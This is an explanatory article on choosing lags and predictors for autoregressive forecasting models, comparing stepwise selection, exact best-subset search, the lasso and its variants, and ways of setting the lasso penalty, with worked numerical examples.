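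Stepwise selection can miss predictors that are useful only together. Suppose the target responds to the change in unemployment, with a coefficient of 2 on lag 1 and −2 on lag 2. Suppose also that unemployment has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between neighboring quarters, and that the error variance is 1. Together the two lags cut the residual variance from 1.40 to 1.00. Either lag by itself cuts it only to 1.39, because the level of unemployment is only weakly correlated with its change. At $T = 80$, a stepwise search using AIC or BIC would usually stop before adding either lag, so it would never try the two together.

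Backward elimination starts from the full model and removes features one at a time, so it would probably keep this pair. But it needs more observations than features, and it can miss the best model because it never adds back a feature it has removed.

### Exact best-subset search

Statisticians long considered exact search infeasible beyond about 30 features. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015) argued in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* that this belief was out of date, because better algorithms and hardware had made integer optimization about 200 billion times faster between 1990 and 2014.

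Their method fixes the number of features $m$ and finds the subset of that size with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Each candidate feature gets a switch $z_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and the solver minimizes the sum of squares subject to

$$-M z_i \le \beta_i \le M z_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le m$$

$\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient, and $M$ is a number larger than any plausible coefficient. A switch at 0 forces the coefficient to zero, and a switch at 1 leaves it free. AIC and BIC both rank models of the same size by residual variance alone, so a forecaster can solve this problem once for each $m$ and then compare the resulting models by either criterion.

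Kimura and Waki (2016), in *Minimization of Akaike's Information Criterion in Linear Regression Analysis*, minimize AIC directly, with a method that shows how a solver can avoid fitting every model. Suppose the best model found so far in the interest rate example has an AIC of 0.04. To check the models without own lag 1, the solver runs a single regression on the other 15 features and gets a residual variance of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.41. No subset of those 15 can fit better than all of them, and the penalty for features only raises the score. Every model without own lag 1 therefore has an AIC of at least 0.41, so the solver can discard all 32,768 of them after one regression.

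This works well when some features are clearly needed. When many features have similar, modest value, the solver can rule out only small groups of models at a time. Bertsimas and colleagues solved problems with hundreds of features and thousands of observations in minutes. With 50 or 100 observations and 1,000 or 2,000 features, their method found near-optimal models in minutes, but proving optimality took hours.

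Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, ran best subset selection with 100 features and 500 observations, which is close to the monthly example. They searched 50 subset sizes, with a limit of three minutes each. The search took about two hours per dataset, compared with 0.8 seconds for forward stepwise selection, and the solver proved its answer optimal for only about 18 of the 50 sizes. The other answers may well have been right, since the solver often finds the best subset long before it can prove that no other is better. But a forecaster who repeated the search every month over a ten-year test would need about ten days of computing.

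Solvers have improved since, and toolboxes such as *El0ps* (2025) make them easier to use. But *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (Chang and Chen, 2025) still describes best-subset search as computationally demanding at scale. In the experiments in *Conic Mixed-Binary Sets* (2020), BIC problems were generally harder to solve than AIC ones.

The extra computing may not improve predictions much. Hastie and colleagues found that forward stepwise selection predicted about as well as best-subset search throughout their simulations. Bertsimas and colleagues had found stepwise much worse, but they had used AIC to decide where stepwise stopped. When Hastie and colleagues chose the stopping point for both methods by prediction error on separate validation data, the gap mostly disappeared, so stepwise's poor results had come largely from AIC rather than from the search.

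### Why a wider search needs a stricter score

The winner's curse is a particular problem for AIC, because its penalty of $2/T$ per coefficient assumes that the forecaster fixed the features in advance. Hastie and colleagues measured the effect of searching with 70 observations and 30 predictors, using the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely a fitted model follows the noise in its data. For least squares on features fixed in advance, the effective degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. They were higher for the best subset of a given size, so AIC's penalty is too low after a search.

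For a rough idea of the damage, take the monthly example with 129 useless features out of 132, and suppose they are uncorrelated. A subset search then amounts to judging each feature separately. At $T = 250$, with error rates of about 16% and 2% per useless feature, AIC would select about 20 of them and BIC two or three. A common-lag search rarely lets in ten useless features at once, so removing the restriction makes the choice of criterion matter more. (Some newer criteria raise the charge as the number of candidates grows.)

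### Crossing the criteria with the searches

In *What is in the model?*, Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025) tested the criterion and the search separately. They paired AIC and BIC with exhaustive search, stepwise selection, a genetic algorithm and the lasso, which produces a sequence of models that either criterion can score. The genetic algorithm is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse model, which helps it get past models that no small change would improve. They also ran the lasso in its usual form, using cross-validation (prediction error on held-out parts of the data) to choose the penalty.

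Xu and colleagues simulated linear regressions in which half of the candidate features had a coefficient of 1 and the other half had 0. One study had 6 candidates and the other had 50. They varied the error variance from 6.25 to 100, the sample size from 50 to 6,400 and the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9, and simulated 100 datasets for each combination. The main measure was how often a method selected exactly the true model.

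With 6 candidates, the best rates and the lowest shares of useless features among those selected were roughly:

| Criterion and search | True model selected, at best | Useless share, at best |
|---|---|---|
| BIC, exhaustive | 100% | 0% |
| BIC, lasso sequence | 100% | 0% |
| AIC or BIC, stepwise | 90% | 3% |
| AIC, exhaustive or lasso sequence | 69% | 10% |
| Lasso with cross-validation | 23% | 30% |

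The criterion mattered more than whether the search was exhaustive or used the lasso. AIC's ceiling is about what one would expect, because if it excludes each of three useless features 84% of the time, it excludes all three about 60% of the time. Stepwise AIC beat exhaustive AIC, which is odd because the two should nearly always agree in large samples with uncorrelated features. The stepwise procedure probably had some further stopping rule.

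With 50 candidates there were too many subsets to search exhaustively, so the genetic algorithm replaced exhaustive search. Only BIC combined with the genetic algorithm or the lasso sequence came close to always finding the true model. AIC with the genetic algorithm almost never found it. This is consistent with AIC excluding each useless feature 84% of the time, since it would then exclude all 25 only about 1% of the time. The search method mattered more here when features were strongly correlated. The lasso sequence then needed far more data than the genetic algorithm to drop useless features, even when BIC scored the models.

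Lags are usually correlated, and in the larger study the correlation between features fell with the distance between their columns, much as it does between lags of one series. But the observations were independent of one another and no feature was a past value of the target, so the experiment doesn't cover the AR part of an AR-X model. The sample sizes are also far from what most forecasters have. Even with the smallest error variance and uncorrelated features, BIC needed about 3,200 observations to find the 25 true features reliably, which would be 267 years of monthly data.

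Xu and colleagues also didn't measure forecast error, and finding the true model is a different goal from forecasting well. The cross-validated lasso was the worst at selecting exactly the true model, but in small samples it found more of the relevant features than the other methods did. A forecaster might accept a few irrelevant features with small coefficients in exchange.

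## How does the lasso choose lags and variables?

The lasso replaces the search over subsets with one estimation problem whose solution sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed it as a compromise between subset selection and ridge regression. Subset selection gives a readable model, but a small change in the data can lead to a very different one. Ridge regression is more stable because it penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, but it keeps every feature.

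For an AR-X model, the lasso minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_{t}\big(y_t - \hat y_t\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_{j}|\phi_j| + \sum_{\ell,\,j}|\theta_{\ell j}|\Big)$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the fitted value from the AR-X equation, for series with their means already subtracted. The first part is the least squares objective, and the second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by the penalty parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the lasso reduces to ordinary least squares, and at a high enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero. In between, the selected model consists of the features with nonzero coefficients. Tibshirani originally capped the sum of absolute values instead, which is equivalent because every $\lambda$ corresponds to some cap.

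### Why an absolute-value penalty gives exact zeros

Take a single feature, scaled so that its squared values sum to 1, and let $b$ be its least squares coefficient. The lasso problem then reduces to choosing $\beta$ to minimize

$$\tfrac12(\beta - b)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.10$ and $b = 0.08$. Raising $\beta$ from zero improves the fit at a rate of 0.08 per unit at first, and more slowly as $\beta$ gets closer to $b$. The penalty rises by 0.10 per unit all the way. Leaving zero costs more than it gains, so the best $\beta$ is exactly 0. If $b$ is 0.60, the gain exceeds the cost until $\beta$ reaches 0.50. In general, the solution is $b$ moved toward zero by $\lambda$, stopping if it gets there:

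$$S(b,\lambda) = \text{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

This operation is called soft thresholding. Ridge regression instead uses the penalty $\tfrac12\lambda\beta^2$, whose slope is $\lambda\beta$. This slope is zero at $\beta = 0$, so a small move away from zero adds almost no penalty, and any feature with a nonzero $b$ gets a nonzero coefficient. The ridge solution is $b/(1+\lambda)$, which shrinks 0.08 to 0.073.

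Tibshirani shows the same thing with a picture for two coefficients. The pairs that satisfy the lasso's cap form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the pairs that fit the data equally well form ellipses around the least squares estimate. The lasso solution is where a growing ellipse first touches the diamond, often at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The ridge cap is a circle, which has no corners, so ridge rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero.

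### Solving for one coefficient at a time

When features are correlated, each one's best coefficient depends on the others, and there is usually no formula for the solution. Coordinate descent handles this by updating one coefficient while holding the rest fixed. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization*, showed that it competes well with the established algorithms on large lasso problems, although most people had ignored earlier proposals to use it. With the columns scaled as above, it works like this:

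1. Start every coefficient at zero, or at any other value.
2. For one feature, subtract from the target whatever the *other* features currently predict. The remainder is the partial residual.
3. Regress the partial residual on that feature alone.
4. Soft-threshold the resulting coefficient by $\lambda$.
5. Go on to the next feature, and keep cycling until the coefficients stop changing.

Suppose the only candidates are own lags 1 and 4. The target has a correlation of 0.7 with lag 1 and 0.5 with lag 4, the two lags have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first update gives lag 1 a coefficient of $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$. This accounts for $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ of lag 4's correlation with the target. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the remaining 0.2 gives lag 4 a coefficient of 0.1. Lag 1 then drops to 0.55, lag 4 rises to 0.125, and after a few more rounds they converge to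 0.533 and 0.133. Least squares would give 0.6 and 0.2.

Friedman and colleagues cite a proof that updating one coefficient at a time converges to the minimum when the penalty is a sum of one term per coefficient, as in the lasso. The fused lasso also penalizes differences between neighboring coefficients, which might seem natural for lags, but the updates can then stop before reaching the minimum. In one of the paper's examples, two neighboring coefficients stop at −0.69 when their best value is −1.05, because only moving both together improves the objective.

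### The lasso path

The lasso path is the sequence of models that the lasso produces as $\lambda$ falls. It starts at the largest correlation between any feature and the target, since above that level every coefficient is zero. In the two-lag example:

| $\lambda$ | Own lag 1 | Own lag 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

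Lag 1 enters at $\lambda = 0.70$, and its coefficient grows as $\lambda$ falls. Lag 4 enters at $\lambda = 0.30$, when its correlation with the residual, the part of the target that lag 1 leaves unexplained, equals $\lambda$. From then on, both lags have the same correlation with the residual. For this reason, Hastie and colleagues describe the lasso as a more "democratic" version of forward stepwise selection. Stepwise selection gives lag 1 its full least squares coefficient before considering other predictors, while the lasso adds lag 4 before lag 1's coefficient reaches that value.

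The coefficients move in straight lines between the points where a feature enters or leaves. Write $X_A$ for the columns of the selected features and $v$ for the signs of their coefficients. As Nicholson and Yan note, the selected coefficients are

$$\hat\beta_A = (X_A^\top X_A)^{-1}(X_A^\top y - \lambda v)$$

This is the least squares formula for the selected features, with a shift proportional to $\lambda$. A feature that has entered the path can leave it if the shift brings its coefficient back to zero.

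Software computes the lasso path on a grid of $\lambda$ values, from which the forecaster must then choose one. It starts the search for each solution from the previous one, which is usually close. With 500 observations and 100 features, Hastie and colleagues computed solutions for 100 values of $\lambda$ in less than a hundredth of a second on a laptop. Their best-subset search took about two hours on a problem of that size.

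### Uncorrelated features: hard and soft thresholds

If the features are uncorrelated and standardized, best-subset selection also has a simple solution. Dropping a feature raises the log of the residual variance by about $t^2/T$, where $t$ is the feature's t-statistic (its coefficient divided by its standard error). It also lowers the penalty by $2/T$ under AIC or $\log(T)/T$ under BIC. AIC therefore keeps features with $|t| > \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and BIC keeps those with $|t| > \sqrt{\log T}$. Both leave the coefficients they keep at their least squares values, which is called hard thresholding.

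With $T = 100$, a standard error of 0.1 and three estimated coefficients, the results are:

| | Threshold | Estimate 0.60 | Estimate 0.18 | Estimate −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, best subset | 0.141 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 |
| BIC, best subset | 0.215 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |

The lasso's threshold here is one standard error. At a threshold of 0.141, it would keep the same two features as AIC, with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.04. *When do stepwise algorithms meet subset selection criteria?* (2007) describes it as well known that, with uncorrelated features, subset selection and the lasso select the same features if their penalties match. Any difference in which features they select then comes from the strength of the penalty. When the penalties match, the methods differ only in that the lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

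Shrinkage reduces the forecast error that selection mistakes add. The table below gives the expected MSFE that each feature adds, in units of $\sigma^2/T$, the amount added by estimating one coefficient by least squares. The lasso in the table uses the same threshold as AIC.

| | Useless feature | Large true coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no selection | 1 | 1 |
| AIC, best subset | 0.57 | 1 |
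| Lasso with AIC's threshold | 0.06 | 3 |

AIC keeps a useless feature only 16% of the time, but it does so when the estimated coefficient is unusually large, and it uses that estimate in full. The lasso keeps the feature in the same samples but shrinks its coefficient almost to zero. However, it also shrinks every large coefficient too far toward zero, by 1.41 standard errors.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on the number of useless features. With three large coefficients and 13 useless features, as in the quarterly example, the totals are similar, at about 10.4 for AIC and 9.7 for the lasso. With 129 useless features and $T = 250$, AIC's forecasts would have an MSFE about 31% above $\sigma^2$, compared with about 7% for the lasso and 8% for BIC. BIC would do well because its stricter threshold keeps out most useless features without any shrinkage. These figures are only a guide,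 since lags are usually correlated.

Hastie and colleagues describe the same tradeoff using effective degrees of freedom. Best-subset selection has more effective degrees of freedom than the number of features it selects, because searching for the subset adds some. The lasso also searches, but its shrinkage offsets this, so its effective degrees of freedom equal the expected number of features it selects. In their simulations, the lasso did better when the features explained little of the target's variance, and best-subset selection did better when they explained a lot. They consider it typical for features to explain 20% of the variance in noisy observational data and rare for them to explain 50%, which would favor the lasso. But a slow-moving series like the federal funds rate is different, because its last value explains most of its variance.

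### Reducing the shrinkage

The simplest fix is to use the lasso only to select features, then re-estimate their coefficients by least squares. With uncorrelated features and matching thresholds, this gives exactly the AIC model, so each useless feature again adds 0.57 to the expected error. The relaxed lasso that Hastie and colleagues tested is a less drastic fix. It takes a weighted average of the lasso and least squares coefficients, choosing the weight by prediction error on separate data. It was the best method overall in their simulations, performing about as well as the lasso where the lasso did well and as well as best-subset selection where that did well.

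The adaptive lasso keeps the absolute-value penalty but gives each coefficient its own weight. Zou (2006) proposed it in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, partly because of the lasso's bias on large coefficients. Each weight is typically one over the absolute value of a preliminary estimate of the coefficient, often from least squares, so coefficients with smaller preliminary estimates get heavier penalties. The method relies on these estimates being reasonable, which is doubtful when there are nearly as many lags as observations.

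SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), by Fan and Li, uses a penalty that matches the lasso's for small coefficients and then levels off, so increasing an already large coefficient adds no further penalty. The problem is no longer convex, however, so an algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

For the same three estimates:

| | 0.60 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, threshold 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
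| Lasso, then least squares | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Relaxed lasso, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso, threshold 0.02 ÷ estimate | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0 |
| SCAD, initial threshold 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0 |

### How unrestricted is the lasso?

Nicholson and Yan write that the lasso "does not require imposing any restrictions on the feature space". This is true in the sense that it can select any subset of predictors. In the interest rate example, it can select only own lags 1 and 4 and lag 2 of inflation. But for any given dataset, the lasso path usually contains only a few dozen of the 65,536 subsets, and the best one may not be among them.

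The lasso can also miss the two unemployment lags that stepwise selection missed. Their true coefficients are 2 and −2, but their effects nearly cancel, so each has a covariance of only 0.1 with the target. A lasso with a threshold of 0.1 therefore leaves both out. At 0.05 it includes both, with coefficients of 1 and −1, half their true size. But at $T = 80$, a useless feature's covariance with the target exceeds 0.05 by chance about 70% of the time, so a threshold that low would include many of them.

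Unlike AIC and BIC, the lasso also depends on the units of the data. Recording inflation as 0.02 instead of 2 makes its coefficient 100 times larger, so the penalty is 100 times larger for the same effect on the forecast. *Lasso Regularization Paths for NARMAX Models via Coordinate Descent* (2017) gives an update for columns on any scale, which is equivalent to soft-thresholding each coefficient by $\lambda$ divided by its column's sum of squares. The threshold is therefore high for features that vary little. Nicholson and colleagues avoid this by first standardizing every series to zero mean and unit variance.

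Correlated lags also make the lasso's selection unstable. If two columns are nearly identical, coefficients of 0.8 and 0, or of 0.4 and 0.4, give almost the same forecasts and exactly the same lasso penalty. Small random variations in the data then determine which column the lasso selects. Peterson and Cavanaugh point out that the lasso may select lags near the seasonal one instead of the seasonal lag itself, though they consider this a minor problem if the goal is prediction.

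The elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's. Because the ridge penalty squares the coefficients, it is smaller when two lags split a total of 0.8 evenly ($0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$) than when one lag has all of it ($0.8^2 = 0.64$), so correlated lags tend to enter together with similar coefficients. Coordinate descent still works, with one extra step that divides the soft-thresholded coefficient by one plus the ridge parameter.

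*Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (Uniejewski, 2024) compared ten penalties on day-ahead hourly prices in Germany and Spain, using a small model with 16 or 17 features and a large one with 229 or 277. Only the elastic net and LQ were consistently more accurate than the lasso. The adaptive lasso and SCAD, which are designed to shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does, were not. LQ penalizes $|\beta|^q$ with $q$ between 1 and 2, so like ridge it doesn't produce exact zeros. Prices in neighboring hours are highly correlated, and spreading weight across them probably helped more than reducing the shrinkage did.

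### Which coefficients to penalize

The basic lasso penalizes own lags like any other feature, which can hurt forecasts of a persistent series. Suppose a monthly series depends only on its last value, with a coefficient of 0.95, and $T = 100$. A threshold of 1.41 standard errors lowers the coefficient to about 0.906. This makes little difference one month ahead, but a forecaster who feeds each forecast into the next one for a year applies the coefficient twelve times. The twelve-month forecast then retains only 31% of today's deviation from the mean, compared with 54% under the true coefficient.

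The lasso can leave the first own lag, or all own lags, unpenalized. For persistent series, Nicholson and colleagues suggest shrinking the model toward a random walk instead of toward zero. The penalty then applies to the distance between 1 and the coefficient on the first own lag, so a heavy penalty makes the forecast equal to the latest value.

By default, Peterson and Cavanaugh's software, *fastTS*, penalizes a series' own lags but not the exogenous features, so that ordinary standard errors are available for those features. This suits their application, forecasting hourly emergency room visits with temperature and a few holidays and months as predictors. It would be a poor default for ten exogenous series with twelve lags each, because all 120 columns would stay in the model.

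### Penalties that respect the order of lags

The lasso applies the same penalty to lag 1 and lag 12 and ignores the order of the lags, even though recent lags usually matter more. Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2014), in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, found in simulations that lasso forecasts got worse when the maximum lag was set too high.

A simple remedy is to penalize longer lags more heavily. *A Survey of Estimation Methods for Sparse High-dimensional Time Series Models* (2021) describes a version by Song and Bickel for vector autoregressions. Deciding how fast the penalty should rise is difficult because the estimates are sensitive to that choice.

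Peterson and Cavanaugh's sparsity-ranked lasso can also favor seasonal lags. For a season of length $m$, one of its weighting schemes multiplies the penalty on lag $j$ by $\exp(-\gamma\cos(2\pi j/m))$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the preference. With monthly data and $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.37 at lag 12 and 2.72 at lag 6, so lag 12 needs about a seventh as much evidence as lag 6 to enter the model. The weight at lag 11 is 0.42, close enough to lag 12's that the method can still confuse the two. Their preferred version instead divides the penalty on each lag by a power of its estimated partial autocorrelation, which makes it an adaptive lasso with a different preliminary estimate. They report that using the coefficients of the full autoregression worked less well.

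Grouped penalties set several coefficients to zero together. The group lasso penalizes the square root of a group's sum of squared coefficients, which has a sharp corner only where the whole group is zero. In *VARX-L*, Nicholson and colleagues group the coefficients of a vector autoregression by lag, with an optional extra lasso penalty that can drop individual coefficients within a group. With a single target series, each group in their lag penalty contains one coefficient, so the penalty reduces to the plain lasso. A forecaster with one target could instead group all the lags of each exogenous series to drop whole series.

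Overlapping groups can impose an order. The 2014 method by Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues, called HLag, has a version that applies this penalty to the lags of each series:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\sqrt{\theta_{\ell}^2 + \theta_{\ell+1}^2 + \dots + \theta_{p}^2}$$

Lag 1 appears in only one of these terms, and lag 4 appears in four. When the penalty sets the term starting at lag 3 to zero, lags 3 and beyond all drop out of the model, so each series gets its own lag order. Searching all such models exhaustively would take 1.8 trillion regressions in the monthly example, but HLag finds one by solving a single convex problem for each $\lambda$. HLag can't skip lags, though, so in the interest rate example it has to keep own lags 2 and 3 to include lag 4.

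The "endogenous-first" penalty in *VARX-L* instead allows exogenous series at a given lag only if the model also includes the target's own value at that lag. It could not select lag 2 of inflation without also including the target's own lag 2, which is useless in the example.

Suo and Tibshirani (2014), in *An Ordered Lasso and Sparse Time-lagged Regression*, introduce the ordered lasso, which pushes the coefficients to shrink steadily as the lag increases. They simulated four predictors with five lags each and coefficients that declined with the lag. Using the best $\lambda$ for each method in each dataset, the ordered lasso had an average squared error of 4.08, against 6.11 for the plain lasso. In a larger simulation, the plain lasso did better after they shuffled the true coefficients so that they no longer declined with the lag. The ordered lasso is therefore a bad choice for a series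 with a strong seasonal lag. It also had no clear advantage over AIC in finding the order of a pure autoregression. In 100 simulated series with three lags, it found the right order 66 times and AIC found it 69 times.

The nonnegative garrote, which Breiman proposed before the lasso, starts from the least squares coefficients and multiplies each one by a weight of zero or more, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. With uncorrelated features it gives the same estimates as the adaptive lasso in the table above. Lyzell, Roll and Ljung, in *The Use of Nonnegative Garrote for Order Selection of arx Models*, adapted it to models with one input series by adding two constraints:

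$$1 \ge w_1 \ge \dots \ge w_{p} \ge 0, \qquad 1 \ge w_{p+1} \ge \dots \ge w_{p+s} \ge 0$$

The weights cannot rise as the lag increases, separately for own lags and input lags, so the method selects an order for each. Lyzell and colleagues simulated a system with nine own lags and three input lags, then fitted a model with 20 own lags and 10 input lags to 1,000 observations. The $\lambda$ with the best fit on 1,000 further observations selected nine own lags and three input lags, matching the simulated system.

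Lyzell and colleagues also tried the garrote on a laboratory device in which a fan moves a plate, with the motor's voltage as the input. Starting from 50 lags of each series, the garrote path with AIC selected nine own lags and three input lags, while an ordinary search over all pairs of orders selected seven own lags and four input lags. After re-estimation by least squares, the two models simulated the held-out data about equally well. The garrote needs far fewer computations when the maximum orders are high, but their version starts from a least squares fit of the largest model, so it requires more observations than features.

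## How is the lasso's penalty set?

With the lasso, the forecaster chooses the penalty $\lambda$ instead of choosing among models. But $\lambda$ determines how many features the model has, so the forecaster still has to choose the model's size, as when using AIC or BIC in a common-lag search.

Both ends of the lasso path usually forecast badly. The forecast at one end is the average of the series, and at the other it comes from least squares on every candidate feature. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) give an example in *lassopack*, a paper about their Stata software, using quarterly growth in West German consumption from 1960 to 1982. The candidates are twelve lags each of consumption, investment and income growth, which makes 36 features for 79 usable quarters. The software computes the path at 100 values of $\lambda$, starting from the smallest one that leaves the model empty. The R-squared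 is 0 at the first value and 0.67 at the last. Most of the 0.67 is probably overfitting, since 36 useless features would produce an R-squared of about 0.46 by chance.

### Rolling validation

The most direct way to set $\lambda$ is to try many values on past data and see which one forecasts best. Nicholson and Yan describe the standard version, rolling validation, which they credit to Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin. It divides the data into three periods, one to start the estimation, one to choose $\lambda$ and one to test the result. With 250 observations, it works like this:

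1. For each $\lambda$ on a grid, fit the lasso to observations 1 to 83 and forecast observation 84.
2. Add observation 84 to the data, refit at every $\lambda$, and forecast observation 85.
3. Continue up to observation 166.
4. Keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest average squared error.

Write $\hat y_t(\lambda)$ for the forecast of observation $t$ from the data before it. The score for each $\lambda$ is then

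$$\frac{1}{83}\sum_{t=84}^{166}\big(y_t - \hat y_t(\lambda)\big)^2$$

The choice of $\lambda$ does not use observations 167 to 250, so they give a fair test of the forecasts. A forecaster who only wants the next forecast can skip the test period and validate up to the latest observation.

Rolling validation is slow. With 100 values of $\lambda$, the example needs 8,300 lasso fits, each using data that differ from an earlier fit's by a single observation.

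The choice of $\lambda$ is also based on few forecasts when the series is short. By default, Ahrens and colleagues' software scores each $\lambda$ on only 11 quarters of the consumption data. Starting the forecasts earlier raises that to 41, but the first models are then fitted to 38 quarters with 36 features. Ahrens and colleagues warn that the default settings have no particular econometric justification.

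Because the scores are noisy, some forecasters use the one-standard-error rule, which takes the largest $\lambda$ whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest. With 41 forecasts, this rule gives a consumption model with five features: lag 2 of investment, lags 2 and 3 of income, and lags 3 and 11 of consumption.

Rolling validation also tends to choose too small a $\lambda$, because it uses shorter samples than the final model does. The lasso objective in the previous section sums the squared errors over all observations, so the best $\lambda$ grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. In the example, the samples average about 125 observations during validation and about 208 in the test period. The best $\lambda$ in the test period should therefore be around 29% higher than the chosen one, even if nothing about the series has changed.

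### When ordinary cross-validation is still valid

Ordinary K-fold cross-validation randomly splits the observations into K groups, usually 5 or 10. It forecasts each group from a model fitted to all the others, then averages the errors. It needs 5 or 10 lasso paths instead of 83, and it tests every observation. But it fits models to data that come after the observations they forecast, so Nicholson and Yan reject it for time series.

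That objection doesn't always hold. Ahrens and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, who showed that K-fold cross-validation remains valid for a pure autoregression if the errors are uncorrelated. A model with too many lags meets this condition if it has no other serious flaw. But if a model has too few lags, its errors in neighboring periods are correlated, so a held-out quarter is partly predictable from the quarters on either side and the cross-validation score is too optimistic.

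This makes K-fold scores least reliable at the high-$\lambda$ end of the path, where the lasso has dropped lags that matter. The result also covers only pure autoregressions, so it may not hold for an AR-X model. One compromise is h-block cross-validation, which leaves a few observations on each side of the held-out one out of the training data.

With any of these methods, the forecaster should restandardize the features for each fit, using only that fit's data. Means and standard deviations from the full sample would leak information about the held-out observations.

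### AIC and BIC along the lasso path

A forecaster can also avoid holding out data by scoring each model on the path with an information criterion:

$$\text{AIC}(\lambda) = \log\hat\sigma^2(\lambda) + \frac{2\,m(\lambda)}{T}$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and for BIC $\log T$ replaces the 2. The forecaster needs to compute only one lasso path, then uses AIC or BIC to select a model from it. LEAR, a lasso autoregression that researchers often use as a benchmark for electricity prices, sets $\lambda$ by AIC in this way.

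Counting the lasso's nonzero coefficients gives a valid estimate of its effective degrees of freedom, because shrinking the coefficients offsets the extra fitting that comes from searching among predictors. Ahrens and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani that this estimate is unbiased.

When features are uncorrelated, the coefficient of a feature the lasso keeps is the least squares estimate shrunk toward zero by a constant, so it varies with the noise exactly as much as the least squares estimate does. If the lasso drops the feature, the coefficient stays at zero under small changes in the data. A useless feature that enters 16% of the time therefore uses 0.16 degrees of freedom on average. In best-subset selection with the same threshold, it uses 0.57, because its coefficient jumps from zero to its full size when it crosses the threshold. AIC's penalty is therefore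 about right for the lasso but too low for a subset search.

Shrinkage raises the residual variance. Shrinking a large coefficient by 1.41 standard errors adds about $2/T$ to the log of the residual variance, the same as AIC's penalty for one feature. AIC therefore tends to favor a smaller $\lambda$, which reduces the shrinkage but keeps a larger number of useless features.

In the consumption example, AICc selects nine features, the five chosen by rolling validation plus lags 1 and 8 of income and lags 2 and 10 of consumption. Compared with the empty model, they lower the log of the residual variance by 0.37 and raise AICc's penalty by 0.26. A common-lag model would need 27 features to include the same nine. The lasso shrinks the coefficients heavily. Its coefficient on lag 8 of income is −0.11, compared with −0.25 from least squares on the same nine features.

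Ahrens and colleagues also used simulations to compare ways of setting $\lambda$. Each dataset had 200 independent observations and 100 features. The coefficient was 1 for 20 of the features and 0 for the rest, and neighboring features had a correlation of 0.9. The table gives averages over 1,000 datasets with an error variance of 1. The last column compares the mean squared error on new data with that of least squares on the 20 true features.

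| Method | Features selected | Useless features | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, AIC | 38.6 | 18.6 | 12% |
| Lasso, AICc | 24.5 | 4.5 | 4% |
| Lasso, BIC | 21.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Lasso, 5-fold cross-validation | 25.6 | 5.6 | 4% |
| Backward stepwise, 10% significance | 37.2 | 18.5 | 42% |

AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation (K-fold with one observation per group) are equivalent in large samples when the number of features is fixed. But 200 observations is a small sample for 100 features, and AIC's small-sample bias makes it choose too small a $\lambda$. AICc mostly fixes this and matches cross-validation in a fraction of the computing time. BIC predicts almost as well and selects fewer useless features, although it can fail when features outnumber observations.

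When AIC set the lasso's penalty, the lasso picked about as many useless features as stepwise selection did, but its extra error was less than a third as large, mainly because the lasso shrinks its coefficients.

### Updating the penalty with each new observation

Rolling validation gives one value of $\lambda$, which may stop being appropriate if the series changes. A simple remedy is to move the validation window forward with each new observation and choose again from the same grid. Nicholson and Yan instead adjust $\lambda$ slightly after every forecast, starting from the value that one round of rolling validation selects.

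Suppose the latest forecast was too high by 0.5, and the formula for the lasso coefficients shows that a 10% higher $\lambda$ would have lowered it by 0.02. A higher $\lambda$ would have been better, so the method raises it. The slope of the squared error with respect to $\log\lambda$ is about $2 \times 0.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$. Nicholson and Yan multiply this slope by a learning rate of 0.1 and move $\log\lambda$ in the opposite direction, so $\log\lambda$ rises by 0.02 and $\lambda$ by about 2%. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

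This version uses gradient descent. A second uses Newton's method, which also accounts for the curvature of the error. The paper's Newton formula has the opposite sign from the one its derivation implies, so a forecaster would do better to implement gradient descent.

The method also avoids solving the lasso from scratch, using an algorithm that Garrigues and El Ghaoui published in 2008. The algorithm first moves along the lasso path from the old $\lambda$ to the new one. It then raises the new observation's weight from 0 to 1, pausing each time a feature enters or leaves the model. The solution has an exact formula between those points, so the update takes very little computation if few features enter or leave.

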